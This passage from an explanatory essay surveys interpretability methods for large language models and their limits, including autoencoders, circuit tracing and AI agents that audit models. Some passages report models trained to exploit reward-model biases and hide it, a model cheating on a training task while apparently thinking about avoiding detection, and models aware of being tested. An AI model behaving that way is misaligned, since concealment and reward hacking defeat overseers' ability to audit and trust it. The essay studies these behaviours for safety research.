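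Gao's team hopes eventually to build interpretable models as capable as GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. If a sparse equivalent took 100 to 1,000 times as many, it would need 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶, about as many as some of the leading models of 2024 and 2025. Limiting the number of active neurons may require less computation. In Korznikov and colleagues' small models, cutting that number from 64 to 8 required layers only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss, but nobody has shown that this holds for large models.

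Researchers could avoid some work if an explanation of a small model also applied to a large one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, developed a test of whether two models solve a task in the same way, based on how similar their internal representations are. On the indirect-object task, models within the GPT-2 and Pythia families matched well, with average scores of 0.73 and 0.92 out of 1, while models from different families averaged 0.13. The results suggest that an explanation of Pythia-160M would also cover Pythia-2.8B, which is more than 17 times as large. However, the test relied on earlier work that had already found the circuit in these models, and the evidence so far covers only a task that researchers had explained years before.

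## How much of a large model present methods explain

Weight-sparse training produces new, small models, so it can't explain the large ones that people already use. Researchers usually study those by building a more readable imitation of part of the model, then checking how well the model works with the imitation in place. The part left unexplained can look tiny or enormous depending on how they measure it.

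### Why one dictionary can score 98% or 10%

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million dictionary entries on OpenAI's GPT-4. It covers the residual stream at a single layer, about five-sixths of the way through the model. From an activation vector x, a standard autoencoder computes a list of feature strengths z and a reconstruction x̂:

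z = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c), and x̂ = W₂z + b.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the tables of weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b and c to minimise the loss described earlier,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The penalty on the right also makes the active entries too weak. Suppose only one feature is present, with a true strength of 2, and λ is 0.4. The autoencoder then minimises (2 − z)² + 0.4z, and the best value of z is 1.8, which is 10% too low. The OpenAI team therefore dropped the penalty and kept only the k strongest entries for each token, so training minimised only the reconstruction error.

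Large dictionaries can also have many unused entries. Without precautions, up to 90% of the entries stopped activating during training, though the team reduced this to 7% in its largest autoencoder. Only 12 million of the 34 million entries in an earlier Anthropic dictionary were still in use. That dictionary is probably the source of the "over 30 million features" that Amodei reported for Claude 3 Sonnet. If so, and if even a small model has a billion features, Anthropic had found about 1% of them rather than 3%.

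To measure what the dictionary misses, researchers run the model with x̂ in place of x and see how much worse it predicts the next token. Earlier work compared the result with a model whose activations at that layer are all zero:

share recovered = (L_zero − L_x̂) / (L_zero − L_original),

where each L is a loss. By this measure, the GPT-4 dictionary recovered 98.2%. But setting the residual stream to zero wipes out nearly everything the model has computed so far, so even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues preferred to ask how much training compute it would take to reach the same loss. The answer was 10% of what OpenAI had spent on training GPT-4. The second figure is more informative, because a model trained with a tenth of the compute lacks much of what makes GPT-4 worth explaining. It is also the cost of replacing just one layer.

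Many papers instead report how much of the variance in the activations a dictionary captures. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tested Google's public autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. On the paper's task prompts, the autoencoders missed 6% of the variance at the first layer and 53% at layer 22. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports autoencoders that captured 80–90% of the variance in most parts of the small language model Pythia-70m, and about as much in an untrained copy. Since the untrained copy had learned nothing, capturing most of the variance isn't enough to show that we understand what a model has learned.

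### Why a bigger dictionary doesn't finish the job

Larger dictionaries do reduce the error, but slowly. When the OpenAI team fitted a formula to its results for GPT-4, the fit was much better if it included an error that stays however many entries the dictionary has:

floor = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

With 32 active entries per token, the full formula gives an error of about 30% of the variance for a dictionary of 16 million entries, 27% for 160 million, and 20% for an infinitely large one. The last figure is a long extrapolation, but larger models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

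The team had not expected a floor on the error. It may come from patternless noise, or from structure that a list of separate directions describes badly. For example, the network that adds numbers on a clock places each number on a circle. Four directions (up, down, left and right) can describe every point on a circle exactly if two of them may be active at once. If only one may be active, ten evenly spaced directions leave an error of up to 10%, and 100 leave up to 0.1%. A search for sparse descriptions will favour the long list, so a reader will see 100 separate features instead of one circle.

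The circle also shows why two dictionaries for the same model can disagree. Turning all ten directions by the same angle gives a different dictionary that fits equally well, and it is random which one training finds. Barez and colleagues list instability across random seeds among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, as does *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026). This is a serious problem for listing all of a model's features, because the list would partly depend on the autoencoder's random seed.

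Features also split as a dictionary grows. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a related kind of dictionary to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but each feature covered only some of the prompts. Features became more specific in larger dictionaries.

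In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. If an autoencoder's dictionary has entries for New York and Los Angeles, those entries can also encode that each is a US city. Activating the "US cities" entry as well would use a second entry without adding information, so the autoencoder learns to leave it inactive. The "US cities" entry then activates for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. Someone who labelled it "US cities" after reading a few examples would be wrong about the two largest. A smaller dictionary has less absorption, but it also captures less of the model.

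### Detectors built on features

An incomplete dictionary might still be useful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders before changing direction, tested this with probes. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, for instance to detect harmful requests. An ordinary probe can use any pattern in the activations, including accidental ones. If all the harmful examples in its training data happen to be short, it may learn to detect short requests. The team predicted that a probe restricted to a few interpretable features would avoid accidental patterns and so work better on kinds of text it had not seen in training. This prediction was largely false. The team got similarly poor results when it used the features to remove knowledge from a model.

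The team still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, and these results don't show that the features are meaningless. But if a dictionary had contained the model's own concept of harm as a single entry, a probe using that entry should have worked well on new text. The probe didn't, perhaps partly because the concept was split across several entries, and a probe can only pick the fragments that appear in its training examples.

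The team also concluded that it had been optimizing the wrong metric. It had spent months reducing reconstruction error at a given sparsity without knowing how low the error had to be or what anyone could do with a dictionary that accurate.

### Tracing an answer through Claude

An autoencoder describes activations at one point in a model, whereas circuit tracing tries to connect the points. Anthropic's version uses a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the MLP blocks. Its features read from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP block there and in every later layer. The reconstructed output of the block at layer ℓ is

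ŷ_ℓ = W₁→ℓ a₁ + W₂→ℓ a₂ + … + W_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ,

where a_j lists the strengths of the features at layer j and W_j→ℓ holds their effects on layer ℓ. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active for each token, and its average error is 21.7%.

Replacing all the MLP blocks gives a complete replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for a small 18-layer model on tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's top prediction matched the original's half of the time. If matches on successive tokens were independent, the two models would match on ten such tokens in a row about once in a thousand attempts.

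That isn't good enough for studying an answer, so the researchers add a correction for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add the difference between the real output and the reconstruction as an error term. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because the researchers built it to, so the match isn't evidence that the two work the same way.

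From the corrected model they draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The connection from one feature to another has the value

a_s × w,

where a_s is the strength of the earlier feature and w is the effect of each unit of it on the later one. Error terms have connections going out but none coming in, so whenever the researchers trace an influence back to one, they can go no further.

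Present methods sometimes reveal surprising behavior, such as a model apparently planning a rhyme. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features there and added one for "green", the likely final word changed. Doing the same at other tokens had no effect. The researchers found similar rhyme features in about half of the poems they examined.

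"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Even in those cases, the researchers found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The figure is an informal estimate, and since the researchers picked the prompts and judged which insights were satisfying, it doesn't show how well the method would work on a random sample of what people ask Claude.

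More formal scores depend on how much credit they give for partial explanations. In one representative graph from the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the answer started at the prompt and the rest at error terms. A more lenient score for the same graph was 80%. Readers can't take in a full graph, so the researchers also remove the less important nodes, which reduces coverage further. For a prompt asking for an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a lenient score of 87%, and one with 27 nodes had 58%.

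The researchers tested the graphs by changing a feature in both the corrected model and the original, then comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, but the squared difference was about 40% of their size and grew quickly over further layers. The researchers describe their accounts as accurate at best "at a very coarse level".

In one case, Haiku refused a malware request written in jumbled capitals and misspelled words. The researchers wanted to know what had triggered the refusal, but almost all the nodes on the jumbled words were error terms. Haiku must have detected something about the request, so the error terms contained information that the model used. Disguised requests are among the cases that safety researchers most want to understand.

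Labels are another source of error. Haiku's arithmetic is simple enough that the researchers could check a feature's activity on every two-digit sum, and they found that they had mislabeled some features. They had labeled one "the answer ends in 5", but it detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They expect to make more such mistakes with features for different shades of refusal, which nobody can check exhaustively.

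### Attention, and a return to neurons

The first graphs copied attention patterns without explaining them. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph shows only that it chose the word because "Sally" appears earlier. The graph leaves out the interesting part, which is how the model found the right word to copy. This omission made the graphs useless for many prompts.

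Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap four months later. An attention score depends on the activations at two positions, the one that is looking for information and the one that may supply it. If both are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

score = Σ_i Σ_j q_i k_j (u_iᵀ M v_j) + terms that involve errors,

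where q_i and k_j are the feature strengths at the two positions, u_i and v_j are the features' directions, and M comes from the head's weights. A hundred active features at each position give 10,000 pairs, but a few often dominate. In the case of Aunt Sally, important heads were looking for a name, and especially for the name of an aunt or uncle.

The method also found a mechanism nobody had predicted. When asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku seemed to use some heads that respond when two things fit together and others that respond when they clash, rather than working out the colour of bananas and comparing it with yellow. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads was enough to change the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

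In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the researchers could see that attention went to the option marked by a "correct answer" feature. Error terms still prevented them from seeing in detail how the model had determined that 1945 was correct.

Other groups now use these tools. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a public version, and the library described in *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) works on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* confirmed that the transcoders reveal interesting structure, but found hints that they divide a computation differently from the model.

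Some researchers have since gone back to plain neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that a small share of a model's neurons is enough to trace a behaviour, and *ADAG* (2026) builds on this with a system that groups the neurons and describes the groups automatically. The original model runs unchanged, and the researchers simplify only the calculation of how much each neuron influenced the answer. This avoids reconstruction errors and is consistent with Cammarata's view that most neurons have one main job. Ameisen's team had earlier found neurons clearly worse than transcoders on every measure, but the team had set weakly active neurons to zero, which the newer method doesn't do, so the two results may not conflict. Even without reconstruction errors, people still have to work out what each neuron does.

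### Dividing up the weights

Autoencoders and transcoders imitate what a model computes, so a perfect imitation could still work differently from the original. Parameter decomposition avoids this by splitting up the weights themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each part responds to one direction in the incoming activations (v) and writes in one direction (u), and Δ is whatever the parts leave out. A second network estimates how important each part is for each token, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each part by some number between g and 1 and requires the model's output to stay almost the same. A part can therefore shrink by any amount when g = 0 but not at all when g = 1.

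When the researchers randomly reduced the unimportant parts of the decomposed model, it performed as well as the original had after 27% of its training compute. When they kept only the clearly important parts, that fell to 8%. They knew of only one other paper that reported this measure, OpenAI's on GPT-4, where the result was 10%. Their 8–27% is an achievement by comparison because they decomposed every layer, while OpenAI decomposed only one, but their model has only 67 million parameters.

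Most of the parts in attention layers span several heads, which suggests that a single head is often the wrong unit for an explanation. In one test of their understanding, the researchers edited the weights by hand and made a predictable change to how the model handles emotions. Their method gave better predictions than transcoders with the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when they trained the transcoders for the same goal, but those transcoders did worse on tests that differed from their training.

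Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, presented a cheaper method in August 2026. They approximate a weight matrix W by the product of two matrices A and B that consist mostly of zeros. For typical activations h, they minimise the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

while limiting the number of nonzero entries in A and B. Each column of A, together with the matching row of B, forms a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. This brings some of the benefits of weight-sparse training to a model that already exists, and it took less than 1% of the data that transcoders needed for equally accurate replacements of single matrices.

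The method was applied to one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. In GPT-2 small, it replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices, and the errors built up to a loss of 3.90. Further training of the nonzero entries reduced the loss to 3.44, about the same as that of a sparse model trained on 140 times as much text. But this training optimized for predicting the next token, not for agreement with the original GPT-2. It may have lowered the loss by changing how the model works, in which case the units no longer explain the original.

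| Method | Model | What the researchers replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | GPT-4 | Residual stream at one layer |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Claude 3.5 Haiku | All MLP blocks, but not attention |
| Sparse weight decomposition | Qwen3.5-27B | One weight matrix |
| Sparse weight decomposition | GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) | All 48 attention and MLP matrices |
| Parameter decomposition | Small model (67 million parameters) | All 24 attention and MLP matrices |

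The methods that cover both attention and MLP blocks throughout a model have only been applied to models less than a hundredth the size of Qwen3.5-27B. Identifying all of a model's parts also doesn't explain how it works. Yan's team examined the two highest-ranked units in each of three layers of a circuit for comparing numbers. Four of these six units seemed to be about numbers or quantities, and the other two about grammar and names.

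### When removing a part is misleading

Most of these methods test a part by removing it and seeing what changes. Self-repair and negative heads make this unreliable. Suppose one attention head adds 4 points to the score of the right answer, and a negative head then halves whatever support the answer has, leaving 2 points. A backup head adds 3 points only if the first head stops working.

If researchers remove the first head, which contributed 4 points, the backup head adds 3 points in its place. Because the negative head halves the total in both cases, the answer's score falls only from 2 to 1.5, and the first head seems to contribute only half a point. The backup head looks irrelevant because removing it alone changes nothing. Removing the negative head doubles the score, so that head looks like a defect, though it may keep the model from being overconfident. Researchers have to remove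 the first head and the backup head together to see how much the answer depends on them.

Kamath and colleagues saw signs of self-repair in Haiku. To stop it from copying "Sally", they had to intervene on between 3% and 10% of its attention heads. When they held the attention patterns of the other heads fixed, so that those heads could not compensate, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. They suspect that heads in later layers start attending to the name when earlier ones stop, but they left closer study for later.

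Some of the compensation happens without a backup head, because transformers rescale their activations to a fixed size. Suppose two parts of the model add vectors of size 3 and 4 at right angles to each other. Their sum has size 5, and rescaling it to size 1 shrinks the two contributions to 0.6 and 0.8. If the first part is removed, the second is rescaled from 4 to 1, so its effect grows by a quarter although its output before rescaling is still 4.

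Removing several parts at once can mislead as well. If two parts push the output in opposite directions, removing both may have no visible effect, and researchers may conclude that neither matters even though removing either one alone would change the output. Bushnaq's team therefore counts both as important, and requires that every combination of unimportant parts be removable. A typical token in its small model has more than 10^2,900 such combinations, so the team can only sample them or search for the worst. A long enough search still finds combinations that break the model.

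Removing a part also shows only what it does on the inputs that researchers try. A part may respond strongly to a prompt but have no effect because a later part suppresses it, and that suppression may be absent on another prompt. This matters for safety, because finding no effect in these tests doesn't show that the part can't have one.

### What coverage would change minds

None of the figures for large models comes from a random sample of parts. The closest comparison is Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test of single weights. In that test, 15% of the weights in OpenAI's sparse model passed the strictest measure, but only 0.4% of those in Pythia-70m did.

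A better test would apply the same approach to, say, 1,000 random parts of a model that people use. Half of the draws should favour parts with large effects on the model's predictions, since most parts in the sample might otherwise have little effect. Each description would need to predict both what the part changes and when it matters. Because of self-repair, these predictions should also hold while researchers randomly alter groups of other parts. A description would have to cover all of a part's activity and nothing else. In OpenAI's autoencoder paper, the description "stop" got a high score even though the feature was for "don't stop" and "can't stop".

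Nobody has agreed on a pass mark. Sceptics expect a long tail of messy rules that people will never get through. They should change their minds if 90% of the sampled parts pass in a model with tens of billions of parameters, and a model rebuilt from such descriptions performs as well as one trained with 90% of the original compute. Even 50% would seriously challenge their view if the share stayed the same in a model ten times as large. Advocates should lose confidence if the share stays below 10% through several more generations of methods, or falls every time models grow.

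Some evidence on the effect of size comes from older work on vision models. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) is based on more than 130,000 human judgements about 767 units in nine image models. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made the units easier to interpret, and no newer model was more interpretable than GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, which Olah's group had studied.

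A sample of 1,000 parts could settle much of this dispute. If 900 passed, the true share would very probably be within two percentage points of 90%. But the sample could still miss rare dangers. Even if all 1,000 passed, up to 0.3% of the parts could be unexplained, or 90,000 features in a dictionary of 30 million.

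## Whether AI systems can do the reading for us

Even if researchers could explain nearly every part of a large model, one person would need years to read the explanations. AI systems could do much of that reading, and they have already described millions of features. When Nanda expressed doubts about what interpretability could achieve, he made an exception for this kind of work by AI systems. But people would still need a way to check that the descriptions are right.

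### How one model describes another's features

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure, automated interpretability, in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They first run a model and its sparse autoencoder on ten million tokens of text and record where each feature is active. They then show a second language model 40 short excerpts that activate one feature, with the active words marked, and ask what the excerpts have in common. One feature was active on phrases like "circle back", "forced to retreat" and "regression", which the second model described as words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. Finally, they give a scoring model this description and some new excerpts, and it predicts which excerpts activate the feature.

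Simulation, the oldest scoring method, has the scoring model predict how active the feature is at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real values, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Detection takes less computation because the scoring model only has to say whether each excerpt activates the feature. Neither method tests how the feature affects what the model being studied writes. Paulo's team found a feature that made Google's Gemma 2 write words related to reputation, although no simple description fitted the texts that activated it. The team therefore also scores some descriptions by intervening on the feature and checking whether the description fits what the model then writes.

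Early results were poor. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* published GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 of the descriptions had a simulation score of at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the most confident descriptions.

Average scores are now much better. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports average simulation scores of 0.57 to 0.71 for features of a small language model, depending on the collection of texts. Average detection scores were 0.66 to 0.69, where guessing scores 0.5. In the best comparable result, descriptions picked out the right passages 87% of the time for the model that Korznikov's team trained to have few active neurons.

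However, individual feature scores are unreliable. When van der Ben's team drew a new random sample from the same collection of texts, the ten best-described features overlapped with the previous ten about as much as they would by chance. Rewording the descriptions made much less difference, so the scoring model was responding to their meaning. The averages are useful for judging a whole dictionary, but not for deciding which entries to trust.

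The procedure also misses rare features. In a Gemma dictionary with 131,000 entries, 15% were never active in the ten million tokens, so there were no excerpts to show. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a model to describe a feature from its direction alone, which could work for these features. But without texts that activate a feature, we can't score its description in the usual ways.

### Putting activations into words

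An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, write a question with a placeholder in it and add the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at that position:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖.

The scaling makes the added part as large as h. The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a film review is positive or which words came next.

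Karvonen's team tested oracles on models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The team warns that oracles often guess wrong and give an answer even when they have little information. A right answer can also mislead, because an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, as anyone who had read the text could (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026).

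Natural language autoencoders don't need examples with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The verbalizer V turns an activation h into a few short passages of English, and the reconstructor R turns the English back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

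‖h − R(V(h))‖².

The copies first learn from summaries written by Claude, after which the reconstructions capture 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Joint training raises this to 60–80%.

The method has helped find faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, even before the prompt gave any plausible clue. Because of this, Anthropic's researchers suspected a fault in the training data, and they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

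But the training objective doesn't require a description to be true, and the researchers warn that the verbalizer may add things the activation doesn't contain. It makes many false claims about the model's input text, and further training did not reduce them. For example, when the input was a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage never mentions. The researchers found that its claims were more reliable when they described broad themes rather than details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. They could establish this only for claims about the text, because nobody has correct answers for checking claims about the model's internal state.

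Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that the description identifies the activation. Directions to "the house where the mayor lives" will get a visitor to the right door even after the mayor has moved out, as long as neither the visitor nor the person giving directions knows about the move. Similarly, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that in artificial tasks where the truth was known, training consistently led verbalizers and reconstructors to develop private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording.

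Fraser-Taliente's team looked for hidden codes in its own descriptions by paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. The tests are less informative about false statements, because a false statement keeps its meaning when it is translated. Another result is more relevant to those. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the difference was noisy.

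Descriptions can become less useful as reconstructions improve. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that every capability they tested improved early in training. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how a model had solved a maths problem or when a book was written. A short final phase of training that rewarded true claims made the descriptions substantially more accurate. Rewarding true claims throughout training made the descriptions vague, presumably because a vague claim is harder to get wrong.

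### Agents that investigate a model

An AI agent can also run a whole investigation, choosing its own questions and tools. Fraser-Taliente's team gave agents a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to investigate, which other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models (the automatic graders used in training) and to conceal this. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could discover the underlying cause of the model's behaviour without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The natural language autoencoder also helped agents that could search all the training data. It did not help agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training, where they quickly found the documents that had taught the model about the biases. It also did not help agents find significantly more of the model's odd behaviours.

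Faults that nobody planted seem to be much harder. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an agent that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's answers and investigates it by editing the prompt. In 26 of 30 answers, for example, Gemma 3 was wrong about the range of a function that picks random numbers. After the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in one of 30 answers. An investigation like this costs one or two dollars.

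The team then tested whether looking inside the model helps predict such results. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some trials it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three tools improved its predictions, or those of GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

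Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted fault is easier to find because it involves something out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is often already visible in the prompt. Their test covers only causes that someone can check by editing a prompt, and it did not let the predictor intervene on the model. Even so, the natural behaviours it studies are closer than planted faults to what auditors will encounter. The agent explained many of these behaviours by experimenting on the model's behaviour, not by reading its internals.

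### Reading the weights themselves

An AI system could also read a network's weights instead of its activations. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a report by Takehi and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra looked at a small network's weights and named the game the network had learned to play. GPT-6 Astra also raised another model's score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of its weights.

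Ahmed tested whether an AI system reading a network's weights follows the network's computation or recognises familiar patterns. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of some image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, as plain text and without tools. One was trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of photographs of vehicles and animals. Claude named the collection and correctly saw that the ten outputs fell into two groups. Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs, which left the network's accuracy unchanged. Claude still found the two groups, but it named the outputs in their usual order, so the names were wrong.

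The AI reader also mistook a network trained on satellite images for a classifier of animal photographs, and labelled one output "frog" even though it was favoured by a feature that responds most strongly to trees. Ahmed ran most of the experiments only once, and on a different model from the one in Takehi's report, so they don't refute that report. But they show that an AI reader can mix correct arithmetic with a guess from memory and present both with equal confidence. AI readers trained for the job may do better. Ahmed cites a system that simulated small transformers with up to 99% accuracy, though it passed some of the calculation to ordinary code.

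### Ten million descriptions and a 5% sample

Suppose an AI system writes ten million descriptions and people check a random 5% of them, or 500,000. At two minutes each, this takes about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. Writing the descriptions costs about $2,000 at Paulo's estimate of $200 per million features, while paying people $30 an hour to check the sample costs $500,000.

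If people check a 5% sample of the descriptions and find no mistakes, they can be fairly confident that mistakes are very rare. The chance that the sample misses all of n wrong descriptions is about 0.95ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is 58. So up to about 58 descriptions, or six in a million, could still be wrong. But if a single description of something dangerous is wrong, there is a 95% chance that nobody checks it.

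If 2% of the descriptions are wrong, the checkers will find about 10,000 mistakes and know the error rate to within 0.04 percentage points. Another 190,000 mistakes will remain in the descriptions they didn't read. A sample of 5,000 would have given them the error rate to within 0.4 points, which is enough for most purposes. The money would be better spent on harder checks of fewer descriptions, and on the entries that matter most for safety.

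All of this assumes that people recognise a mistake when they see one. The "US cities" feature, for example, is inactive for New York and Los Angeles, but a checker who reads only texts that activate it will approve the label. If 3% of the descriptions have this kind of fault, 300,000 will be wrong and the checkers will report no mistakes. A larger sample wouldn't help. The checkers need to see texts where the description predicts activity but the feature is inactive, and what happens when someone changes the feature.

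People may not be better judges than AI systems. In 2023 GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions of neurons than people did, but *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that an automatic system did better than human volunteers at describing features of a vision model and predicting their activity. Although that comparison covered only two features, it suggests that people checking an AI system's work will sometimes be less accurate than the system.

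### Mistakes that two models share

An alternative is to have another AI system do the checking, but this works well only if the two systems make different mistakes. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the answers of text classifiers, using test sets in which half of the classifier's answers were wrong. A model that always gave the correct label would therefore score 50%. On several datasets, the predicting models scored above 70% when they knew only the task and the class names, so they must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier.

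Explanations changed these predictions only slightly. Three of the models, from different developers, gave the same prediction about 85% of the time. If two models were each right 70% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree at most 58% of the time. Because AI systems can make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Poché's team also tried replacing the class names with codes, so that the predicting models would have to use the explanations. The best-performing "explanation" just revealed which class each code stood for. The team recommends including more cases that the classifier gets wrong, comparing every explanation with one that only reveals the answer, and using several predicting models.

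A verbalizer is even closer to its subject, because it starts as a copy of the model it describes. If a model can't put something into words, such as the secret trigger for a hidden behaviour, its copy may not be able to either. But in one experiment, a verbalizer described something that the original model could not report. Bazzani and Mossing asked the small model Qwen3-8B to work out the native language of people who had written essays in English. It did better with the verbalizer's descriptions of Qwen's activations than with the essays themselves. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the essays, did much better still.

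### Understanding a model or trusting a second one

Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, makes the best case for understanding an AI system by asking it questions. In his example, a doctor questions a system's diagnosis and learns that it linked the patient's tiredness to iron deficiency, which is common at that age. The doctor knows that this assumption fails for a group the patient belongs to, and so can catch the mistake without looking at any of the system's internal features. Barez would judge an explanation by whether it lets the expert notice such a mistake, and would count it as a failure if it made the expert trust a wrong answer.

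Šekrst and Geld think people who rely on a verbalizer are accepting testimony. They worry that a regulator will treat its descriptions as a confession, or their absence as proof of innocence. Yogesh likewise calls activation oracles a learned interface to a model's activations, and says having a useful interface is not the same as understanding.

Either side can be right, depending on whether the person can check the answer without consulting the AI again. Someone who learns that the names "max" and "min" caused Gemma's mistake can change the names and see the mistake disappear, and can predict what will happen with "upper" and "lower". That person understands something about Gemma, even though an agent did all the work.

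For now, people who ask a verbalizer what a model believes mostly have to trust its answer, as when it reports that Claude believes it is being tested. When Anthropic's researchers made some test prompts more realistic, the verbalizer tended to mention tests less often. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, the same would happen if the activation only recorded how artificial a prompt looked. Anthropic's researchers also compared an AI grader's reading of 186 descriptions with their own and found 97% agreement. This shows that the grader reads the descriptions as people do, not that the descriptions are true.

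### A test of delegation

To find out whether people can safely delegate the reading to AI systems, researchers could collect a few thousand questions about a model in everyday use and establish the answers by experiment. The questions should cover behaviour that nobody deliberately trained into the model, including rare behaviour. One group of people would answer them from the model's conversations alone. A second group could also question an AI system that has a full account of the model. A third group would use the same system, but researchers would secretly make some of its answers false.

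If the first group gets 70% of the questions right and the second gets 90%, the account is useful. If the third group scores 50% on the questions with false answers, its members were trusting the machine and would have done better without it. If they stay near 70%, they are noticing when something is wrong, which is what Barez asks of an explanation.

The experiments by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues are an early version of this test, with AI systems in place of the people. The tools that read activations failed the first comparison because they added no information beyond what was in the conversation. The team also trained models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to other models to help them make predictions. This helped weak models, but strong models made worse predictions because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

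## What an explanation needs before it can support a security claim

An explanation that is sometimes wrong can still help people investigate a model, because they can check whatever it leads them to. An explanation must meet a much higher standard to support a security claim, which is a claim that a system will not do a specified harmful thing, even when an attacker chooses the inputs or the system itself works against the inspection.

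### Finding a mechanism and ruling one out

To show that a model contains a mechanism, researchers only have to find it once. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the verbalizer's descriptions of its activations indicated that it was thinking about how to avoid detection. Such descriptions can be wrong, but researchers can follow them up with other methods, even though most of the model is still unexplained.

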